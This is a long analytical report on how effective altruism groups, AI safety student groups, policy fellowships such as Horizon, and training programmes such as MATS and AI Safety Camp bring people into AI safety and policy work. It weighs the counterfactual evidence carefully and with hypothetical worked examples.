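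In an August 2022 document that complicates these replies, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship was open to people who, like the foundation, cared about global catastrophes and the long-run effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later page about the programme did not include the sentence about shared interests. That sentence probably encouraged people with EA sympathies to apply for the first cohort, and perhaps discouraged others, but it is not evidence of how many of those admitted had such sympathies.

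Horizon was also a small part of what the foundation spent in Washington. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million in two grants, and the RAND Corporation, a much older think tank, received more than $15 million in 2023. A count based on funding could attribute nearly every job at the Georgetown centre to an EA funder, but one reader estimated that well under ten of its researchers focused on safety.

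The article also states, without giving a number, that researchers affiliated with EA "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Leung's appointment shows that people from organisations with EA ties reached senior posts there, but one appointment can't show what share of the staff they make up.

### Investigations since 2023

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, apparently from autumn 2025, reports that Horizon had placed nine fellows in the offices of Republican members of Congress and six in those of Democrats. Horizon had also placed fellows in the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

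The article's argument about influence rests largely on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists favour these controls, and Horizon's profiles of two fellows mention work on the subject. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of such chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

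This is weak evidence of EA influence, because many people support export controls for other reasons. The Washington Examiner itself notes that national security hawks favour them too. A Republican senator worried about China did not need an effective altruist to suggest the idea, although a fellow with technical knowledge may have helped him turn it into a bill.

There is little evidence on what fellows believe, but the same article contains some. A source close to Horizon, who knew fellows socially, said they held a wide range of views on EA and some were sceptical. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. These essays are stronger evidence than the source's account, because the source may have wanted to protect Horizon.

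EA became a bigger political target in 2026. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a series of attacks by senior officials. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology dangerous. The article says many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies, but it doesn't estimate how many work there or in government.

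### Money, recruitment and belief

Reports of this kind tend not to distinguish between receiving a salary from an EA funder, entering the field through EA, and holding EA views. A policy fellow can easily receive such a salary without having entered the field through EA or holding EA views.

Maya, a hypothetical applicant, is finishing a doctorate on computer chips at Binghamton University. She sees the Horizon fellowship on the university's careers site and applies because she wants to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons. Horizon accepts her and pays her $130,000, some of it from Good Ventures, to work for a Senate committee. She has never been to an EA meeting and thinks the idea that AI could kill everyone is far-fetched. A reporter could accurately describe her as a Senate aide on an EA billionaire's payroll, but most readers would then be wrong about how she got the job and what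 she believes.

Other applicants come through EA. EA's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Horizon would learn a lot about recruitment by publishing how many fellows first heard of the fellowship on the board, how many through a university and how many through a colleague.

The three links can be combined in other ways, as Maya and three more invented people show.

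| | Paid by an EA funder | Recruited by EA | Holds EA views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, a fellow on a Senate committee | yes | no | no |
| Tom, a British civil servant who chose AI policy because of his student EA group | no | yes | yes |
| Elena, a think-tank fellow in Brussels who came through an EA group but has since rejected its ideas | yes | yes | no |
| Grace, a career diplomat who took up AI policy at work and later became an effective altruist | no | no | yes |

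A reporter tracing funding would link Maya and Elena to EA. A survey of how people entered the field would identify Tom and Elena, and a survey of their beliefs would identify Tom and Grace. All three methods would show that half of these policy staff have a link to EA, but each would count a different pair.

If Maya would have become a chip designer without Horizon, Horizon's funders could fairly count her as a result of capacity building. But she would be poor evidence that EA groups and conferences supply policy staff, because no EA group or adviser spoke to her.

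### Why policy staff are hard to count

It is harder to find policy staff and see what they work on than it is with technical researchers, who usually sign their papers. Policy staff write memos, briefings and draft bills that go out under someone else's name or stay private. In April 2023 a RAND researcher emailed a proposal for licensing AI to members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet, which RAND told Politico was because the proposal was not yet final. Outsiders could connect him with the proposal only because the email leaked.

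Job titles don't help much either. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...*, reported in October that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. In most offices AI is one of several subjects an aide covers, so someone who spends a third of her time on it may have a title that doesn't mention technology. Committee staff tend to have more technical knowledge, but the party in power hires most of them, so a change of majority can quickly make a list of them out of date.

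Policy staff also have more reason than researchers to keep quiet about EA. An aide in a Republican office or an official at the Department of War who mentions having belonged to an EA group might now lose influence or a promotion, while a machine-learning researcher risks little more than teasing. Horizon publishes its fellows' names, so they can't easily hide who paid them, but they don't have to tell anyone how they became interested in AI or what they think of EA. An anonymous survey would help, though answers may still be easy to trace in an office with only one AI fellow.

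No source appears to have counted how many people work on severe risks from AI in Washington, London or Brussels, or how many of them entered through EA, share its views or would be doing something else without it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses data on more than 600 fellowship alumni but does not show how many still work in the field one, two or three years later.

The fellowships' totals don't show what share of AI policy staff came through them. Horizon has about 115 fellows, including those it planned to place in 2026. GovAI had 141 from 2023 to 2025, judging by its reports, and Talos claims 83 alumni. The total of about 340 is equal to two thirds of the roughly 500 non-technical workers in McAleese's estimate for 2025, but the two figures cover different groups. The 340 include biotechnology specialists, people who have left the field and probably some who took two of the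 fellowships. McAleese's estimate leaves out people like Maya, because a Senate committee is not an AI safety organisation.

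## AI safety groups and EA groups at the same universities

Student groups can reach people before they choose a career, whereas fellowships such as Horizon mostly take people who already want to work on AI or another new technology. At several universities, an EA group and an AI safety group have recruited from the same student body at the same time. Comparing the groups at these universities offers the best chance of finding out which kind brings more people into AI safety.

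The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who ran Stanford's EA group and then helped start MIT AI Alignment, a student group on AI risk. According to his *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), MIT's AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applicants as its EA programmes, with similar levels of outreach.

Among applicants with relevant backgrounds and accomplishments, the gap was wider. The AI safety programmes drew around two dozen students who had done significant research or excelled in international competitions, such as the mathematics and science olympiads, while the EA programmes drew very few. Jeyapragasan writes that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge roughly matched this pattern, probably with slightly lower ratios, and guesses that several other universities did too. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon had also seen a lot of interest in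 AI safety there, and said few people came to both kinds of event.

Jeyapragasan calls his evidence anecdotal and gives no counts, so a ratio of five to one could mean 100 applicants against 20, or 500 against 100.

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written by the two groups' organisers in late 2022, describes their methods. Within three months, a weekly reading group of about 15 students had grown into two large organisations. Their introductory course drew more than 230 applicants across the two universities. About 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the update was written.

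They had presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem, with less emphasis on its ethical importance. They advertised to advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked students with many friends in those subjects to recommend the course in direct messages. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on the topic they taught. Harvard's group had its own office, and 85 people, including guests from OpenAI and Anthropic, came to two retreats. More than a dozen organisers each gave over 10 hours a week, the equivalent of at least three full-time staff.

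These methods probably explain part of the gap in applicants' backgrounds. A group that advertises in advanced mathematics classes will attract many strong mathematicians, whatever its subject. The groups may also have differed in overall effort even if their outreach was similar. Jeyapragasan does not say whether MIT's EA group had comparable staff, retreats or expert teachers.

The AI safety course also lost many more of its participants at MIT, where AI safety had its clearest lead in applications, than at Harvard. The organisers suspected that this was because the MIT group had no office, the course started later, fewer groups of friends took part together, and MIT students had a particular dislike of reading groups.

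### Why AI safety drew more applicants

A course with AI in its name attracts people who want to learn about AI. An MIT student might join because she finds neural networks fascinating or hopes to work with them, without having thought about how to do good. Many participants most liked the recent research on the inner workings of AI models. The course covered it in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many of their classmates had left, and the organisers planned to move it earlier.

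This broad appeal makes applications harder to interpret. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe founding a group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) that defined AI safety to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. Most of its members turned out to care mainly about present-day harms, and many had applied with a different subject in mind from the one the founders most wanted to discuss.

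Jeyapragasan also found that graduate students and professors engaged much more with AI safety groups than with EA ones. Later evidence is mixed. *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), which collects the opinions of organisers from 13 AI safety groups, reports that most found graduate students hard to attract. Georgia Tech's group did better. In autumn 2025, 54 of the 150 applicants to its technical course were master's or doctoral students, according to *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* by Khire, yix and colleagues. At least six professors had also promised the group that they would contribute to a research centre for AI safety.

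Another explanation is that students can worry about AI without accepting EA's ethics. EA groups usually ask people to consider how much they owe to strangers, animals and future generations. Someone who expects AI to endanger her own family doesn't need to consider those obligations to worry about it. Jeyapragasan's impression was that a large portion, maybe most, of the people working full-time on existential risk from AI were motivated mainly by something other than impartial concern for everyone, though he cites no survey for this.

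He thought the fall of FTX had made EA less attractive, but had affected students at top universities much less than he had expected. Most of them saw the crash as a story about cryptocurrency. The timing also suggests that FTX was not a main cause. The introductory course at Harvard and MIT had run for about two months by the end of November 2022, so most of its 230 applicants must have applied before FTX collapsed that month. They also applied before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI safety could evidently attract many students at these two universities without either event.

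Money may also have played a part. Jeyapragasan notes that paying organisers, renting offices and holding retreats at large venues can look odd for a club that promotes altruism. A technical club has less need to justify the same spending, so it may find it easier to offer students something impressive.

### Applications and careers

Jeyapragasan had doubts about his own conclusion. AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know whether early enthusiasm would lead to careers, while EA groups had a longer record. Strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting career changes than he supposed. Many of the people he expected to have the most impact had got into EA first and later switched to AI, and they would not have joined an AI safety group at first.

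One reader replied that recruitment numbers are an incomplete measure, because people who join EA often devote much of their lives to it and stay for a long time. Nobody yet knew whether members of AI safety groups would do the same. Other commenters knew people who had gone through AI safety programmes, could not find safety jobs or did not want them, and went to work on making AI more capable.

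Organisers' experience gives some support to the view that motivation matters. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports a poll in which organisers voted nine to three against choosing participants for talent over motivation. If they are right, a large number of olympiad medallists among the applicants is less promising than it looks.

Later in 2023, in a talk transcribed as *Community building in effective altruism panel discussion*, Jeyapragasan told an EA conference that he had moved towards thinking EA groups created something that AI safety groups did not. He had been surprised by how many of the people most involved in his AI safety group were already effective altruists or later became so. The first group is evidence that EA supplies AI safety groups with committed people, and the second suggests that AI safety groups also recruit for EA. He did not say how many people were in each.

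Jessica McCurdy, who was head of groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and sat on the same panel, had written a companion to his article, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* (McCurdy, 2023). It advised organisers to run whichever kind of group they would run best. McCurdy argued that EA groups also produce people who work on AI safety, so an excellent EA group might produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. In a footnote she called the argument "a bit handwavey" and said she was unsure there was enough evidence for it.

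Her main evidence in favour of EA groups was that one had influenced almost everyone at a recent summit. But the summit was for organisers of university groups, who are among the people most likely to have benefited from one. Her criticism of the evidence for AI safety groups was more persuasive. The successful ones were about a year old, at top universities, with unusually talented organisers and a great deal of money. Their results might not last, might be hard to repeat elsewhere, and might be expensive to achieve.

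The leading AI safety groups have lasted. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) still counts the MIT and Harvard groups among the field's strongest sources of talent. However, *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026) reports that CEA had to revive several EA groups at top universities, including Stanford's. It also reports that engagement with CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025.

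It is less clear that the results spread. The founders of the UBC group had hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety, and 58 people applied for their first technical course. They asked participants how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Average agreement was 3.41 at the first session (22 responses) and 3.69 at the last (16 responses).

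Even this small rise may have come from lower-scoring participants dropping out, without anyone changing their mind. If the 16 were all among the original 22, and the six who dropped out had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the other 16 would already have averaged 3.69. Josh had believed that good arguments about AI risk would redirect many students because they give their careers so little thought. He took the results as evidence against this. Still, about seven former participants now work in AI safety, and he guesses that the group helped lead at least some of them there.

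### Placements from AI safety programmes

Kairos is a non-profit that funds and mentors the organisers of AI safety groups. It also runs SPAR, in which people early in their careers work remotely with experienced researchers on three-month projects. Kairos (2026) identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes.

Kairos got this figure by having an AI agent search for what its past participants were doing, then having staff check each case. They counted only organisations that met a fairly high standard for working on AI safety or policy. The total could be too low, since an automated search will miss people with little about themselves online.

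The figure is very incomplete evidence about student groups. It covers all of Kairos's programmes, so some of the 80 may have done a SPAR project without ever joining a group. Kairos also doesn't give the total number of participants, so the success rate is unknown, but SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its next round.

Kairos believes that a large fraction of these careers are mainly due to its efforts. It says that it reaches people early, that many of them had used no other AI safety programme, and that it surveys participants before and after. Other programmes can't be credited with the careers of people who hadn't used them, but those people could still have found the field through the news or a friend. Finding the field that way has become easier. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said recent events involving AI had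 sparked their interest.

Pathfinder, the Kairos programme for group organisers, grew from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. This figure measures input to AI safety groups, and several organisers may run one group. Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* explains that Pathfinder replaced a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy had funded such organisers itself, so some of the growth comes from students whom Open Philanthropy would previously have funded.

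More than 15 members of one group at Georgia Tech took up AI safety roles in the 2025–26 academic year, which Khire and colleagues call an outlier. They count both paid fellowships and full-time jobs in this total, but don't say how many of each. Members joined METR, Meta's alignment team and MATS, among others, though MATS does not guarantee a job afterwards.

The Georgia Tech group accepted about 169 people onto its courses that year, from 359 applications. Fifteen placements would be 9% of those accepted, or 4% of applications. Both rates are inexact because some of the people placed probably joined in an earlier year. At UBC, about seven of roughly 50 participants would be 14%, which looks better than Georgia Tech's rate, although Josh was disappointed with his results and the Georgia Tech organisers were pleased with theirs. The two groups defined success differently and allowed different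 amounts of time for it.

It is also uncertain how many of Georgia Tech's placements the group caused. Almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship or seemed likely to stay in AI safety had shown an interest early on. The group may have been good at finding such people and introducing them to employers, which is useful, but some of them would have entered the field without it. One member says in a comment that the group played a substantial role in drawing them into AI safety and eventually into full-time work on it.

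Kairos's 80 may also include some of Georgia Tech's members, since the group's list of placements includes SPAR projects.

### The missing figures for EA groups

No EA group or supporting organisation appears to have published a count of members who went on to AI safety jobs. The closest evidence is McCurdy's remark on the 2023 panel that a retreat she had run led to "possibly two counterfactual Open Philanthropy hires". She did not say whether either person worked on AI, and organisers tend to remember the retreats that went well.

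CEA chose EA groups at 10 top universities, including MIT, Harvard and Stanford, for extra support. By 2027, it wants each group to have at least eight highly engaged members a year taking significant actions motivated by EA principles, which could include taking a job in animal welfare or global development (CEA, 2024). If half of the eight chose AI safety, a group that met the target would add four people a year to the field, compared with Georgia Tech's 15 or more. But the target is for an ordinary year and Georgia Tech's figure is from an exceptional one, and a significant action may be a bigger step than a short fellowship.

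CEA's figures fit the claim that EA groups attract fewer applicants. In autumn 2024, almost all of the 10 groups had at least 20 people sign up for their introductory courses, which CEA considered promising. Two years earlier, the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT had drawn 230 people between them. The comparison is rough, since a group with 100 sign-ups would also count as having "at least 20".

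Supporters of EA groups and supporters of AI safety groups seem to cite the same result, the top ranking of university groups in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. McCurdy cites it in favour of EA groups in the slides *Rekindling the Fire*, while Chin and Rodskog cite it in favour of AI safety groups. The survey did not separate the two kinds, but AI safety groups were rare in the years it mostly covers, so the result probably supports the case for EA groups more.

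In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former EA group president complains that every highly engaged effective altruist they know has converged on AI safety. If that is common, a general EA group may send more of its keenest members into AI safety than its talks on poverty and animal welfare would suggest. But this is one person's impression, and not everyone who settles on AI safety finds a job in it.

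### When an EA organiser starts the AI safety group

Comparing the two kinds of group is also difficult because EA groups helped create many of the AI safety groups. According to *AI Safety University Organizing*, the number of AI safety university groups grew from almost none to about 70 by October 2024, and many began inside EA groups. Jeyapragasan ran Stanford's EA group before helping found MIT's AI safety group. Gabe Mukobi, who chaired the panel, led Stanford's EA group and then its AI safety group. The founders of UBC's AI safety group looked for teammates at the university's EA club, among other places.

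The organisations that support the groups have a similar history. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) set out a plan for CEA to develop a support service for AI safety groups and then make it an independent organisation. The resulting mentoring programme moved to Kairos in 2024 (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024, *Introducing Kairos*) and later became part of Pathfinder. So if Kairos's programmes work well, some of the credit belongs to EA community building, even when the students they help have never been to an EA meeting.

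Suppose an EA group persuades a student, Sofia, to work on AI safety. She starts an AI safety group, which places six people in the field, and then takes a safety job herself. If each person is credited to the group they joined first, the AI safety group gets credit for six people and the EA group for one. If the EA group is credited with everyone who entered the field because it recruited Sofia, it gets credit for all seven and the AI safety group for none.

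The right count depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to keep funding both groups should use the first count, because Sofia's group already exists and would survive if the EA group closed. For a university with neither group, the funder needs to know whether someone like Sofia would have come forward without an EA group to recruit her.

In 2022, many AI safety groups might not have started without an EA group at the same university. More of them probably would now. Chin and Rodskog found only 37 AI safety groups at the top 100 US universities, and they have begun looking for founders at the others through LinkedIn, Reddit and personal recommendations. They say that students who start a group today may have learned about the available support online or at an EA Global conference. EA still supplies some founders, but it now competes with other ways of finding them.

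A group's measured results also depend on whether the count includes organisers such as Sofia. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* says organisers have often had the most impactful careers to come out of these groups. One of the Georgia Tech group's three main success stories is Parv Mahajan, who became an organiser within about a week of a dinner with another organiser and is now chief of staff at METR. Leaving organisers out may therefore miss a group's best results, but including them can give an AI safety group credit for people whom an EA group had already recruited.

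AI safety groups have been moving away from EA. In the 2024 poll, organisers disagreed, by nine votes to three and a half, with the statement that it was fine to hold social events jointly with their university's EA club. Some worried that EA's reputation would harm their groups, or that students curious about AI would stay away. As the groups separate, it should become easier to tell which group recruited each person.

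### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would compare an EA group and an AI safety group at the same university in the same year. Comparing Georgia Tech's AI safety group in 2026 with Stanford's EA group in 2020 would mix up the effect of the type of group with differences between the universities and with the growth in AI safety jobs and public concern about AI.

The groups compared should also use the same amount of money and organisers' time. Jeyapragasan's comparison held only outreach roughly equal. EA groups also spend on other causes, which complicates the comparison. A funder who cares only about AI should count the EA group's whole budget, while one who also values work on global poverty should count the members who go into that work as a further benefit.

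Researchers would then have to follow everyone who took part, including those who dropped out, and use the same definition of an AI safety job for both groups. A short follow-up would favour the AI safety group, because members of an EA group may spend a year choosing a cause before they start looking for work. Kairos thinks its most promising participants now need only five to nine months to start doing useful work, but that estimate covers only the fastest people in programmes devoted to AI.

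A group with five times as many applicants as another could still supply fewer workers. In a hypothetical example, two groups at the same university each spend $50,000 in the same year.

| | AI safety group | EA group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 60 |
| Accepted onto the introductory course | 120 | 50 |
| Finished the course | 60 | 40 |
| In an AI safety job two years later | 5 | 6 |
| Would not have that job without the group | 2 | 4 |

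The AI safety group gets five times as many applicants as the EA group, but only one and a half times as many people finish its course, because it can't teach all 300 applicants and half of those it accepts drop out. Many of those who finish wanted to learn about machine learning, and they go on to ordinary technology jobs. A larger share of those who finish the EA course are willing to change their careers. Most of the people who get safety jobs through the AI safety group were already heading for the field, so the group adds two workers at $25,000 each, while the EA group adds four at $12,500 each.

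Slightly different numbers reverse the result. If 10 of the 60 people who finished the AI safety course had safety jobs two years later, and half of them got those jobs because of the AI safety group, that group would add five workers and the EA group four. Nothing published about real groups rules out either version.

Much of the missing information would be easy to collect. In June 2023, Gledhill suggested in *Why EA Community building* that EA and AI safety groups would benefit from coordinating how they gather data. Zach and Oscar acknowledged in 2026 that CEA still needed to get better at evaluating its work. Kairos is testing a shared database of people who have taken part in programmes or applied for jobs, and hopes it could also track what the programmes achieve. If EA groups contributed their members' records, with permission, researchers could compare the two kinds of group at every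 university that has both.

There is fairly good evidence that AI safety groups attract more applicants than EA groups at strong research universities, and more with technical training. There is no comparable evidence on which kind of group supplies more workers. If a university has neither, an organiser who only wants to fill AI safety jobs would probably do better to start an AI safety group, since several of these have reported placements and EA groups have published none. The case for turning a healthy EA group into an AI safety group is weaker, because if few people attend both, as at Carnegie Mellon, the new group may never reach students the EA group would have persuaded.

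## What advisees and trainees say would have happened otherwise

Nobody has published a figure for how many student group members would not have got an AI safety job without the group. Career advisers and training programmes have tried to estimate the same number for the people they help, mostly by asking them.

### How 80,000 Hours counts a changed career

In an early survey, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked people to be "brutally honest" about whether engaging with it had caused them to change their career plans significantly. Sixty-six people (32%) said yes and 139 said no. Staff then read people's descriptions of their old and new plans, which were usually one to three sentences long, and judged which changes counted. They warned that this judgement was liable to bias.

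Many of the early plan changes had little to do with AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) covers 107 people who had made significant changes, and 39 of them were pursuing careers in which they could earn money to donate.

80,000 Hours at first counted a plan change as significant if someone's confidence in a career option had shifted by 20%. *New definition of a significant plan change* dropped this rule, partly because the rule "confused causation with attribution", that is, counterfactual effect with credit. Its 2018 review instead counted anyone who said they had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. This definition is clearer, but respondents still have to guess what they would have done otherwise.

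A switch to a slightly better job and one that transformed someone's career each counted as one change, so 80,000 Hours sorted changes into bands, such as 10 and 100, by the counterfactual impact it expected from each. A change rated 100 represented about as much extra good as ten changes rated 10. *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* also reports that donors and researchers typically thought getting someone into one of the more senior jobs one to three years sooner was worth over $1 million in extra donations.

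These ratings made the total depend on a few people, so mistakes about them could change it a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review for more detail about what they would have done without the charity. Some gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed, and she estimated that the review had overstated the charity's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours rechecked its own records, it found that five changes rated 100 or more, which together had counted for at least as much as 50 changes rated 10, no longer met its standard.

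Cotra's check does not justify halving every self-reported figure, because she looked at top cases, and the largest claims on any list are the most likely to be exaggerated. Some of the exaggeration may also have come from the charity's staff rather than the people they had helped. But her check shows that detailed questions can produce quite different answers from quick ones. 80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too optimistic, especially about people who already had ties to EA, because the community often helps people change careers without an adviser.

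The charity then built two new systems. In the first, it counts a "criteria-based" change when someone has taken a different job or graduate course and estimates at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the second, it investigates the most valuable cases and measures them in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, a unit that gives more weight to valuable work and less to work far in the future. Staff need hundreds of hours to produce these figures, which lag by years, and two raters often disagree about the same case.

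The adjustment for value also depends on one's view of the cause. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could reasonably value an AI safety career at close to zero. The adjustment is of little use for measuring the workforce, because nobody can convert a total of adjusted years back into a number of people.

Criteria-based changes are easier to interpret because they require at least a 30% chance, by the person's own estimate, that they would not have made the change without 80,000 Hours. In the charity's 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said it had increased their impact, and 266 of them had made a change that met the criteria. If their estimates were correct, 80,000 Hours made the difference for about 80 of them if all were exactly at 30%, and for all 266 if all were certain. Staff thought 19 of the changes were especially impressive and another 69 moderately so. These figures cover every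 cause, not just AI safety. The survey also can't be used to estimate how often advice changes a career, because 80,000 Hours promoted it to its own audience and sent personal messages to people it had already helped.

### The charity's latest figures for AI safety

80,000 Hours does not appear to have published a count of career changes into AI safety. The newest update listed on its *Organisational reviews* page is for late 2025, and recent reviews mostly report placements, meaning jobs and other openings that people found through its services. It knew of 142 placements from its job board in 2024. 80,000 Hours also surveyed 91 organisations, and its *Half-year update* reported about 181 more.

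These placements cover all causes and include volunteer positions and fellowships, among them MATS and Horizon, so they overlap with those programmes' own counts.

The headhunting figures are more relevant to the AI safety workforce, because this service now concentrates on AI safety and governance. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours carried out 491 searches for employers and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. In 15 cases from 2025, the employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it was not otherwise considering.

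The evidence shows that without 80,000 Hours' search, employers would probably have missed the candidates they hired for these 15 jobs. It doesn't show that the jobs would probably have stayed empty, as 80,000 Hours says, because the employers might have found other candidates. In an August 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half of those eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database, so employers often find people without its help. Some of the 15 may also have moved from one AI safety organisation to another, which would fill one vacancy but create a second.

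### What MATS alumni reported

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely. The true figure is probably below 78%, because people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey from their old training programme.

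MATS also reports that for 78% of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is separate from the 78% working on alignment, and it is much harder to interpret because it combines two answers of different strength. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, since almost any event in a person's career might not have happened if the year before had gone differently. "Probably" means that the programme more likely than not made the difference.

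Suppose that "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" an 80% chance, and that 100 people answered. If 70 of the 78 chose "possibly" and 8 chose "probably", the programme would have caused about 20 publications. If 8 chose "possibly" and 70 chose "probably", it would have caused about 58. MATS could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the two numbers separately.

Even then, the answers would be about publications. Someone who spends months on a project at MATS and writes it up obviously would not have written the same paper elsewhere, but they might still have been in the field. The most common kind of publication was also a LessWrong post, and writing one is very different from having a job in the field.

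Some alumni described what they would have done instead. One would have spent more time learning to program and then probably done some safety research later. Another would have stayed in a job as a machine learning engineer, which they thought might have given them better engineering practice. A third probably would not have gone into technical research, but was unsure whether the change was for the better. The programme seems to have redirected the third person's career, but only brought forward the first person's safety research.

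The same report quotes an alumnus who had organised two conferences. It records three answers about the programme's influence, which are that the outcome probably wouldn't have happened in any form without it, that it happened less than six months sooner because of it, and that it happened more than six months sooner. These can't all be true of one event, though some may refer to one conference and some to the other. Anyone adding up such answers would have to choose which to count.

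MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. The published analysis covers 106 of them. It is unsigned but presumably MATS's own work, since it is part of a review of how the programme chose its summer 2026 fellows. According to the written conclusions, between 50% and 80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation. The accompanying table implies about 95%, and also puts about 81% at a leading AI company. Either most respondents were counted in both columns or the responses were miscoded.

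The analysis is also inconsistent about what alumni credited. In its conclusions, alumni named professional connections and a stronger CV more often than skills, but in its table, research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV with 30 and connections with 24. Given these inconsistencies, the figures deserve little weight. According to the analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are best treated as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

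The eight-to-one ratio of safety to capabilities jobs that a commenter gave for MATS alumni comes from records of their careers. It is far less favourable than the 2024 survey, in which 35 people had safety jobs or internships and one worked on capabilities. Later cohorts may have gone into different jobs, but the gap is also what one would expect if people who went into capabilities work tended not to answer the survey. (Two more of them did reply, too late for MATS to include.)

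The eight-to-one ratio of MATS alumni working on safety to those working on capabilities leaves out alumni who do neither. It would be the same whether 80 of 100 alumni worked on safety and 10 on capabilities, or 40 worked on safety, 5 on capabilities and 55 had left AI. It also doesn't show what MATS changed, since the same people might have divided between safety and capabilities in much the same way without it.

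### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, paid the firm Arb to assess its impact. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) discloses that both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton led the investigation independently, though the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

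Arb Research surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. To avoid relying on the people who chose to answer, it also looked up the careers of 101 participants in three earlier camps and checked who had published on AI or AI safety before and after their camp.

| Method | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published after the camp, but not before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
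| The same, leaving out those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Told the survey that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who did not reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The assessors did not count papers from the camp project itself, or follow-up work on it, as later publications. This makes their figures more useful than the MATS figure, which includes papers written during the programme. They considered 7.9% the most reasonable of the four rates. They estimated with 70% confidence that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

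The survey also separates strong effects from weak ones. Another 8 of the 24 respondents said the camp had given them a nudge but that they were already heading towards safety research. Seventeen of the 24 worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, so a programme that reported only where its alumni ended up could have claimed a success rate of 71%. Only 4 of the 24 said that the camp had been pivotal in getting them started. (Elsewhere the assessment refers to five such people. One of them is a co-founder of Arb.)

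The 7.9% estimate is still a guess about cause. Arb warned that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, and that those who seem to leap suddenly into research may not have needed the camp. Leaving out experienced researchers doesn't solve this. A determined student with no publications would count as one of the eight even if they might have published a year later without the camp, while an experienced researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch from another branch of AI would be left out.

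With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the camp would spend $6,000 to $60,000 per added researcher at Arb's range of 5–10%, and about $37,500 to $187,500 at 1.6%. The 1.6% rate is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the camp was pivotal for none of the 225 people who did not answer the survey, which is unlikely. But the case for the camp depends heavily on how many of them it was pivotal for.

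Holton had expected nearly all participants to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised to find clear examples of people whose careers had changed course. The assessment's conclusion was therefore not decided in advance, despite who paid for it. Its estimate of how often a training programme adds someone to the field is the best published, at roughly one participant in 13.

### Clay's data on nine fellowships

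*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives some idea of how often several programmes can claim the same person. Christopher Clay built its dataset by going through the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Talos.

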